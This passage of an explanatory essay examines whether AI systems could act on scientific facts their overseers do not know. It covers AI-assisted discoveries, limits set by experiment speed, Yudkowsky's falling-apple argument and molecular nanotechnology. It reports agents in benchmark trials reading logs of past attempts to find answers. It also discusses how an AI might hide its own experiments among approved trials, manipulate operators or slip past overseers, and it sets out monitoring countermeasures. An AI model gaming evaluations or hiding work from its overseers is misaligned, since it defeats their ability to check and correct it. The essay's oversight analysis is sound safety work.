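This argument leaves out errors that appear as contradictions between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, where no influence can travel faster than light. A system could notice that contradiction without any new data. Published experiments had also provided the main clue, showing to within a few parts in a billion that objects made of different materials fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, this was a coincidence. Zahavy's argument also applies poorly to quantum theory, since physicists in 1900 already had several experimental results they could not explain.

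Evaluators can also avoid leaked answers by inventing the laws that an AI has to discover. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, puts AI agents into simulated worlds and asks them to find the hidden rules. In one of its two benchmarks, each model gets three runs in every world and only the best counts. This is generous, because a model with a 30% chance of success per run would succeed at least once in three runs about 66% of the time. In early trials, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read those instead of working out the rules. The evaluators had not intended this route to the answer, though it depended on a file they had overlooked rather than on a law of nature they did not know.

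### A repeating pattern in the DNA of viruses

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that its AI model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the finding to CRISPR, which scientists first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. CRISPR turned out to be part of a defence against viruses, and scientists later adapted it into a tool for editing genes.

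Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, undescribed reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy of Claude noticed a series of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to a gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein.

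The search needed no new experiments, because other scientists had already collected the sequences. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that they made the system and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes, despite that headline. Anthropic says the system's function is unknown, and no outside scientists had reviewed the paper when Anthropic announced the result.

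Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed that Claude had made the discovery independently. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that work.

If the agents drew on those conversations, Claude had repeated something people told it. Even if they did not, the case suggests that people may already know something an AI system finds by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI systems can get far ahead of people, but better evidence that they can quickly find interesting patterns in data that people have collected but not fully examined.

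In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

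### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to problems that had been open for decades. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

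The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. This average excludes the problems on which the model failed. If OpenAI spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used about 32 hours of computing per family of results, which is still very little for a problem that experts have not solved.

The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, because one had a wrong sign and the other two depended on that manuscript, and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians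 about the release, but the panel did not endorse the results.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps or basic axioms by fixed rules, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

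Without a Lean version, a reader has to follow the argument, which can be difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to understand that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor.

### A proof that people could check but not understand

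The Riemann hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof is correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

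The organisations used several independent checking programs, in case one had a bug. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. An evaluator could take the same precautions with a proof from a system that might be trying to deceive people.

A person still has to confirm that the code states the right problem, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, the proof would be trivial, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept that proof, but it wouldn't establish anything about real primes. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that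 Alpöge had proved the hypothesis as it is stated in Lean's standard library.

Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad, who had supervised the person behind an unfinished rival proof, criticised Alpöge for releasing something he did not fully understand. Nobody yet understood the whole proof in December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

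The case partly answers Yudkowsky's argument that people could not check a plan built on facts they do not know. The mathematicians could not follow the whole argument, but they knew every rule it was allowed to use, and a computer could apply those rules across 17 million lines. That put them in a better position than the medieval engineer, who did not know one of the rules his drawing relied on.

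Some mathematical discoveries would have practical uses. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. If an AI system discovered a fast way to factor them, it could read encrypted data without using any new fact about nature. If the system showed people the factors it found, they could multiply them together to confirm that the method works, even without understanding it. They could not check this way if the system kept its answers hidden.

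### Physics on paper and physics in a laboratory

In early 2026 Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, took an unsolved problem about gluons to OpenAI. Gluons are the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, and physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter in a given way. Physicists had usually assumed that one type of amplitude was zero. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula showing that it is sometimes nonzero, and a more powerful internal model proved the formula. Strominger said that he and his colleagues might have found the trick the next day or never, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

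The formula was a previously unknown consequence of a theory that physicists have used for 50 years. Physicists could check it by hand, without an experiment, because it was a claim about the theory. No collider could test it directly, because it applies only to special cases in which momenta are complex numbers or space-time has two dimensions of time.

A claim about nature has to be tested by observation, even if its mathematics is perfect. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity as an example. Einstein's theory gave the right value for the shift in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers already knew that value. The theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested, which astronomers could not test until a solar eclipse in 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory. If an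 AI system had produced the same equations, astronomers would still have had to wait for the eclipse to test that prediction.

Physicists now face a similar problem with a proposed theory of quantum gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper about it on 25 November 2026, after extensive work with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. He claims to get finite answers from calculations that usually give infinity. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions, including one critic who called the paper a publicity stunt. Physicists can check whether his mathematics is consistent, but several theories of quantum gravity already exist, and no experiment has distinguished between them.

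Discoveries in chemistry are easier to test. Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one used AI to develop a new way of joining carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule, and tested it in an automated laboratory. Inc. Russia reports that most of the reactions in the first series of 384 experiments gave disappointing results. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. After 31 days the project had made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The AI systems had proposed something new and useful despite an incomplete understanding of the chemistry, and people found the mistakes through experiments.

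Checking a result can take longer than discovering it, even when no laboratory work is needed. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The table compares this paper with four of the other results.

| Result | Time to find it | Time to check it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
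| OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids | 88 hours | 17 hours, including translation into Lean | Mint |
| Riemann hypothesis | months | 1 day, once the Lean code existed | Mint |
| Gluon formula | 12 hours for the proof alone | 1 week by hand, including writing the paper | Harvard Gazette |
| Physics paper by two chatbots | hours | weeks | Sky News Arabia |
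| Enzyme system | 21 hours | short RNAs confirmed, function still unknown | Hindustan Times |

The two results that people checked by machine took less time to check than to find. Checking the other three took longer or is still unfinished.

Evaluators can also be wrong about physics they think they know. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers that had been marked wrong on standard physics tests, and found that the models had made real physics errors in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Most of the answers were marked wrong because of ambiguous questions, mistakes in the official answers or bad grading. When a system becomes better than its examiners, they can't assume that a surprising answer is a mistake.

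Logan Wright, a Yale physicist who lets Claude control a laser experiment, expects that an AI system will soon design an experiment that people can't understand. They could still do an outcome test by running the experiment and seeing what happens, but they would have to decide beforehand whether it was safe.

### Has any system acted on a fact its evaluators did not know?

As of December 2026, no public report describes an AI system using a regularity of nature that its evaluators did not know. AlphaZero won games with ideas that its opponents lacked, but those ideas followed from the rules of chess. The Riemann proof is about numbers rather than nature. Claude found a pattern in viral DNA, but it could not have used the enzyme system because no one, including Claude, knew what the system does.

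Thompson's tone circuit is still the closest case. But the search produced the kind of circuit he had asked for, and he noticed its strange behaviour by examining it.

The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. If a system had used an unknown fact and left no visible effect, nobody would have reported it. The record is also short, because before 2026 AI systems produced few results that experts had not already reached. Some evaluators were already behind in September 2026, when OpenAI said its model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not say which ones. Until OpenAI identified them in October, about a month later, outside evaluators could not look up what the model had proved.

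## Does new science have to wait for slow experiments?

AI systems have made most of their discoveries so far in mathematics or in data that people had already collected. A system would usually have to test a new fact about nature before using it, and tests take time. Slow tests would make it harder for the system to learn a fact before people do, and would give its overseers more chances to notice what it was doing. How much harder depends on the experiment cycle time, the time it takes to run one trial, read the result and start the next.

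### The case for waiting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, he predicts that not much would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that the AI couldn't learn how cells age just by reading, because nobody has collected enough data. It would need experiments on living things, which can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, partly through simulations, but people would have to check the simulations against real cells, at the cells' own pace.

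Kelly takes his example too far when he says that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. In 2019, 19 years after the LEP collider shut down, physicists corrected its measurement of the number of neutrino types by interpreting its old data more accurately.

*Contra EY*, a 2022 forum post that replies to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", estimates from history that an AI system would need at least 30 years before it could do without people. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but it could draw on 40 years of experience with aircraft. New kinds of technology took much longer. By the post's count, 27 years passed between the start of the Wright brothers' work and the first mass-produced aeroplane. The post adds that an AI system would depend on people at first, because even highly automated factories need them to bring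 materials and adjust the machines.

The post's examples make this figure doubtful. Vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA) appear in both the fast list and the slow one. Moderna produced the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but 36 years after researchers first synthesised mRNA. Most of the delay came from developing the general method. An AI system might therefore need weeks if it could use an existing method, but far longer if it had to develop a new one.

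A commenter on the post adds that some of the historical delays had little to do with experiments. For example, few people were seriously working on submarines for much of the 63 years in the post between an early submarine and the first to sink a warship.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new AI method changes the world only after companies turn it into products and people change how they work, and that each stage has its own speed limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, whose developers can correct failures only after they occur in real use. People may also refuse to be test subjects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many such limits lie outside the AI systems, so a system could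 not remove them by improving itself.

Much of this argument is about changing a whole economy, but a system could cause harm through an unknown fact without doing that. A single successful Rowhammer attack can compromise a vulnerable computer, even if nobody else ever uses the technique.

The limit on knowledge is more relevant. Narayanan argues that the main obstacle in chess was computing power, while in medical research it is knowledge that nobody has yet. Some knowledge also exists only in people's habits. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much of what organisations know is unwritten.

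Published papers can leave out details that other laboratories need to repeat an experiment. Around 1980, physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and for about 20 years Western laboratories could not reproduce the result. A team in Glasgow succeeded only after Russian researchers came to work with them. The papers did not explain, for example, how to grease the thread that held the crystal. One of the Russians did this by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. An AI system that had read every paper would not have found such details in them.

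### Ten times faster, but not a hundred

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei accepts such limits but still expects enormous gains. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that could hold them back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

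In biology, an experiment on cells can take days or weeks, one on animals months, and one on people years. Amodei still guesses that AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He points out that a few researchers make many of the important discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than a long search. Some discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, laboratories can also work on them at the same time.

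He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another. He heads an AI company, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but he has also worked as a biologist.

A short calculation shows what his estimate requires. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting nobody can shorten, and suppose AI does everything else *s* times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

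1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of a ten-year project, and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the project takes 2.08 years, a 4.8-fold speedup. Even an infinitely fast thinker would need two years. For a tenfold speedup, waiting can take up no more than 10% of the original time, unless AI also finds a way to do fewer or shorter experiments. Amodei expects some progress of this kind, such as methods that let scientists learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals.

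Unlike the other limits, rules about clinical trials and laboratory safety slow down only a system that follows them. A system willing to harm people could skip some of the waiting that Amodei allows for, but it would still need access to people, animals or cells to experiment on.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a powerful mind could learn much more from each observation than people do. In the story, a much cleverer humanity sees stars brighten and dim, one every second. The changes form a grid of about 4.2 million bits (ones and zeros), and ten years later another grid begins to arrive. People discover that the grids are successive pictures of a world with different physics, and they work out many of its laws. The senders, who think slowly and are not very clever, turn out to be running humanity's universe on a computer.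 Humanity then secretly gains power over their world in three days of the senders' time.

Those three days last half a billion years for the humans, so they have nearly 2,000 years to think for every second that passes for the senders. Even with that much time, they read the senders' physics papers and get the senders' laboratories to make things for them. The story therefore better supports the claim that thinking about other people's experiments is powerful than the claim that experiments are unnecessary.

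Yudkowsky then claims that, in our own universe, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of the video, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's theory. He does not claim that the video would confirm general relativity.

He supports this with a limit from information theory. Before seeing any data, a reasoner divides 100% of its probability among many hypotheses. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the probability that remains, so twenty bits can pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰). A high-definition video frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with 24 bits each, or about 50 million bits. On this count alone, three frames could distinguish between 2 to the power of about 150 million theories.

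Yudkowsky's standard for ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so simpler explanations are favored at the start. No real computer can carry out the method in full, but Yudkowsky uses it to show that the theoretical limit is far beyond anything human scientists have achieved. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to that limit.

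A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the number of bits matters less than what they are about. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on has many bits but shows almost nothing. Successive frames of a falling apple are very similar, so frame 21 adds little to the first 20. Yudkowsky agrees that redundant bits add nothing and that bits can't reveal anything about something unrelated to them. They disagree about how much an ordinary video reveals about gravity, and part of that is easy to calculate.

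Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of roughly

*GM*/(*rc*²) = (4.0 × 10¹⁴) / (6.4 × 10⁶ × 9.0 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass, *r* is the distance to the Earth's centre and *c* is the speed of light, all in metres, kilograms and seconds. In a fall of one metre, the difference is about 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. If the webcam shows a metre in a thousand pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, 1.4 million times the difference.

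At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts to fall in the first frame has dropped about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third. Those distances are just enough to show that it is accelerating. Relativity changes the 22 millimetres by about 0.015 nanometres, much less than the width of an atom.

Averaging many measurements can reduce random errors, as it did for researchers measuring the power use of smart cards. But to reduce an error by a factor of 1.4 million, the superintelligence would need about 2 trillion independent measurements. Even a perfect measurement of one fall would not be enough. The superintelligence has to work out the strength of gravity from the same video, so a change of 7 parts in 10 billion would look like slightly stronger or weaker gravity.

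Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to an observation. If both theories predict the same pixels, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If general relativity took 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely and would remain so after the video.

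titotal doubts that the video would even favour Newton's law, in which all masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal gives about a tenth of this, because of a slip in the calculation.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To detect the attraction between ordinary objects in 1798, Henry Cavendish used a torsion balance and lead balls of about 160 kilograms each, in a closed room that kept out draughts.

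A viewer who didn't know about the Earth might prefer other explanations, such as a floor that pulls on things. titotal also suggests that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, but this alternative helps Yudkowsky's case. Someone in a small closed room can't tell from falling objects whether the room is on a planet or accelerating through space, and Einstein built general relativity on that fact. A superintelligence that noticed this would have one of the main ideas behind the theory, though the apple would give it no reason to think that nothing can travel faster than light.

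Yudkowsky could therefore be right that a superintelligence would think of general relativity. But an agent that acts on an unknown fact has to know which of its many hypotheses is true, and the video can't show that. Old astronomical records would have been far more useful, because they contained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century.

### Discoveries already in the library

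A real AI system would start with much of the world's published science, as titotal acknowledges, not with three frames of video. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published papers can contain a discovery that none of their authors has made. He was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers and toes until the skin turns white. Patients often had unusually thick blood, and their blood cells clumped too easily. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and reduces clumping. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other, but Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

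Swanson had found the connection without an experiment, but doctors still needed one to know whether he was right. In 1989 they published a small controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in people who had only Raynaud's syndrome, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease. Earlier papers had not shown this difference.

An AI system could look for such links on a much larger scale. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, and a person who spent one second on each would need almost 16,000 years. But almost all the pairs are useless. Suppose 500 contain a real, undiscovered link, and the system recognises every one but also wrongly picks one in every million useless pairs. It would then have 500 true leads and about 500,000 false ones, so only about one lead in a thousand would be real. Better judgement would reduce the number of false leads, but experiments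 would have to separate those that remained from the real ones.

The false leads matter more if each attempt takes weeks or could expose what the system is doing, and less if the system needs only one lead to work and loses nothing when an attempt fails.

### Simulating the experiment

Simulations can replace some experiments. Engineers test bridge and aircraft designs on computers, where a trial takes minutes and endangers nobody. This works because people know the relevant equations and have checked simplified versions of them against many real bridges and aircraft.

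*Contra EY* doubts that this extends to biology. It points out that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave only one shape for each protein and left out the other molecules that proteins bind to. Part of this objection is out of date, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and many smaller molecules. But it too learned from measured shapes that biologists had spent 50 years collecting, and it is least reliable for molecules unlike any measured before.

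Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, set a firmer limit on prediction. AI Impacts gives the brain as an example. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days to the forecast. A superintelligence could build better instruments, but each extra ten days would require another thousandfold improvement.

### Laboratories run by software

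Robots can shorten the cycle by preparing samples day and night, and software can choose the next experiment as soon as the last one ends. The best-known early attempt was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. In November 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous work.

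In 2024 other chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The A-Lab's software had looked for compounds in which each kind of metal atom occupies its own fixed positions. The critics thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the metals had probably mixed at random over the same positions, making the product a compound chemists already knew. X-ray patterns of the ordered and mixed versions can look very similar.

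Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, defended it as showing that a laboratory could plan and carry out syntheses by itself, but accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. The robots had made many materials quickly. The dispute was about the interpretation of the results, which an automated laboratory can get wrong just as quickly. An AI system that relied on such mistakes would base its plans on materials that did not exist.

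In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open cells. The model designed mixtures, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method and produced 27% more protein per litre.

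This experiment avoids one of the delays that Kelly describes. Cell-free reactions finish within hours because nobody has to grow a new batch of living cells for each mixture. The six rounds also averaged about 6,000 mixtures each, far more than a person could prepare by hand. But the model adjusted the amounts of mostly familiar ingredients rather than searching for a new effect. The experiment involved only one protein, and people still handled supplies and improved the procedures. The two companies that reported the results are also the ones that would benefit most from them.

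The study and the chemistry project by Google DeepMind and Molecule.one show that AI systems can already learn from physical experiments they help design. Neither shows an AI system discovering a dangerous fact or running experiments that people had not approved.

### From milliseconds to decades

The table gives rough cycle times for different kinds of experiment and the number of cycles that fit into a year if each starts as soon as the last one ends. The chip-making time comes from *Contra EY*, and the others are estimates or examples.

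| Experiment | Time for one cycle | Cycles in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | 1 millisecond to 10 minutes | about 53,000 to 32 billion |
| Trying a new circuit on Layzell's board | 8 milliseconds | about 4 billion |
| Repeatedly opening a memory row between refreshes | 64 milliseconds | about 490 million |
| Running and analysing a chemical reaction | 4 hours to 3 days | about 120 to 2,200 |
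| Growing and testing cells | 3 days to 3 weeks | about 17 to 120 |
| Making a new chip | 14 to 24 weeks | 2 or 3 |
| Building a new particle collider | about 15 years for the Large Hadron Collider | less than 1 |

Software and hardware research is among the fastest because the experiments can run on a computer. Mathematics is similar where a computer can check the proofs. In *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, Dasey contrasts these fields with materials and medicine, where someone has to make the material or treat the patient and then see what happens.

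The longest delays mostly come from building equipment. A finished chip can run millions of tests while engineers wait for the next version. The Large Hadron Collider took about 15 years to build, but its particle bunches now cross tens of millions of times a second. Some measurements are slow even on finished equipment. Fermilab's muon experiment collected data for about six years because it was measuring such a small effect.

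How long an experiment on living things takes depends on biology as well as equipment. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, and better robots cannot make them divide every second.

Running many trials at once can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose one of a million substances has a certain effect, and a laboratory can test mixtures of them. If it tests one mixture at a time and halves the possibilities each time, it needs 20 rounds. If it tests a thousand mixtures at once, it needs two rounds, one to find the right group of a thousand and another to find the substance within it. If each round takes a week, the search takes two weeks instead of 20. This does not work if the substances interfere with one another, or if nobody knows what to test next until the previous result arrives.

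Slow experiments therefore provide more protection against some kinds of unknown fact than others. To discover an unknown law of physics, a system would probably need new data from large machines or extremely sensitive instruments. Testing for unknown consequences in chemistry and biology usually takes days or weeks per trial, unless the links are already in published papers. Slow experiments provide the least protection against unknown properties of an existing computer.

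An AI could also learn relatively quickly how to manipulate its operators, which was Yudkowsky's main example in 2022. A chatbot gets replies within seconds or minutes and can talk to many people at once, so it could learn which messages affect them without ordering any equipment.

### What overseers would see

Slow experiments are often visible because they use people, buildings and money. An AI system would need a factory to make a new chip, and to get cells or chemicals it would normally need a supplier and someone to handle the deliveries.

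An AI that needed to hide its work would also lose time. A commenter on *Contra EY* expects AI with human cooperation to do trial-and-error research much faster than people do, but thinks secrecy could be a serious constraint. An AI working in secret could not hire a thousand technicians or ask the best-equipped laboratory for help without explaining what it wanted.

But people can watch an experiment without understanding its purpose. In the protein study, software checked that the robots could physically carry out each of GPT-5's designs, but that check doesn't show why GPT-5 chose the design. A person who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 mixtures in an average round would need 100 hours. If a system used 1% of the study's 36,000 trials to answer a question of its own, each of those roughly 360 trials could look like a reasonable attempt to make cheaper protein.

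Overseers could make this harder by limiting the materials a system can order and requiring it to predict the results of each group of trials. They could then compare its predictions with the actual results and look closely at trials that seem to contribute little to the stated aim. These checks would catch careless or wasteful experiments more easily than ones that serve both the stated aim and a hidden one.

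Experiments inside a computer need no deliveries of equipment or materials, and may look like ordinary calculations. Overseers can still record which programs the system runs, how heavily those programs use memory and how often errors occur, or they can prevent the system from running its own programs at all. They have to set this up beforehand, because a data centre that records only crashes would have no record of a million failed attempts to change one bit in memory.

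## The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

For more than 40 years, scientists have argued about whether machines could build objects one molecule at a time. Known physics seems to allow such machines, but nobody has made one. An AI system that used them would be relying on an unknown consequence of known laws. The dispute therefore gives some idea of how well experts can judge such a consequence before anyone has tested it.

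### Feynman's small hands and Drexler's proteins

The physicist Richard Feynman said in a talk in December 1959 that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom" (Feynman, 1960, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*). He contrasted this with anti-gravity, which would be possible only if the known laws were wrong.

Feynman imagined an operator whose levers control ten sets of mechanical hands, each a quarter of normal size. Each set then makes ten sets a quarter of its own size, and so on. After six steps there would be a million sets, each about 1/4,000 the size of the operator's hands. A billion lathes shrunk to that scale would contain less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman also warned that small parts would stick together. At that scale the attraction between molecules outweighs gravity, so a nut would not fall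 off its bolt.

Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed starting with molecules instead. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins following genetic instructions. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) suggested that people could design new proteins as machine parts. Machines made from those parts would position reactive molecules to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials that did not need water.

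At the time, chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that a designer doesn't need to predict how natural proteins fold. A protein of 1,000 amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Natural proteins are harder to predict because evolution keeps any protein that folds well enough to work, even if it is barely stable.

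This was a good forecast. Drexler noted in 1988 that chemists had designed a small protein from scratch that was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size, though there was still no general way to predict how natural proteins fold.

### Making a reaction happen by pushing

Mechanosynthesis means building molecules by mechanically placing reactive atoms or groups where they are wanted. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists choose conditions in which enough of the collisions produce what they want. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace mechanosynthesis to Drexler's 1981 paper. A tool carries a reactive group to a workpiece, the group bonds to the workpiece, and the tool pulls away. titotal, the physicist who criticised Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, compares this to laying a brick by gluing your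 hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build objects in this way, possibly including copies of itself. Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. In a more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated how such machinery might perform.

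One problem is that heat makes everything vibrate, including the arm that holds the tool. The typical sideways movement of the tip in any one direction is

σ = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is the thermal energy, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and *k*<sub>s</sub> is the arm's stiffness. For a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.014 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. The tip would be more than 0.1 nanometres out of place about once in 30 billion tries. If the arm were one-tenth as stiff, the tip would be that far out of place about once in 11 tries. This is one reason Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials.

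*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes Drexler's summary of his results. Drexler expected a device to carry out a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches bits. Small machines can work this fast because their parts travel such short distances.

But at a million atoms a second, one device would need about 19 billion years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon. The plan therefore needs an enormous number of devices, which is why copying matters. If a machine of a billion atoms could build a copy of itself at that rate, the copy would take about 17 minutes. After 60 doublings, or 17 hours, there would be 10¹⁸ machines weighing about 23 kilograms in total. This assumes unlimited raw materials and power, and no trouble getting rid of heat.

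### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he attacked the idea of assemblers in a Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. He wrote that such robots would "never" exist.

Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it, so a robot would need a separate finger to control each one. In passages that Finney (2001) quotes, Smalley says the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across. The fingers would be too fat to fit there because they are made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off in the right place.

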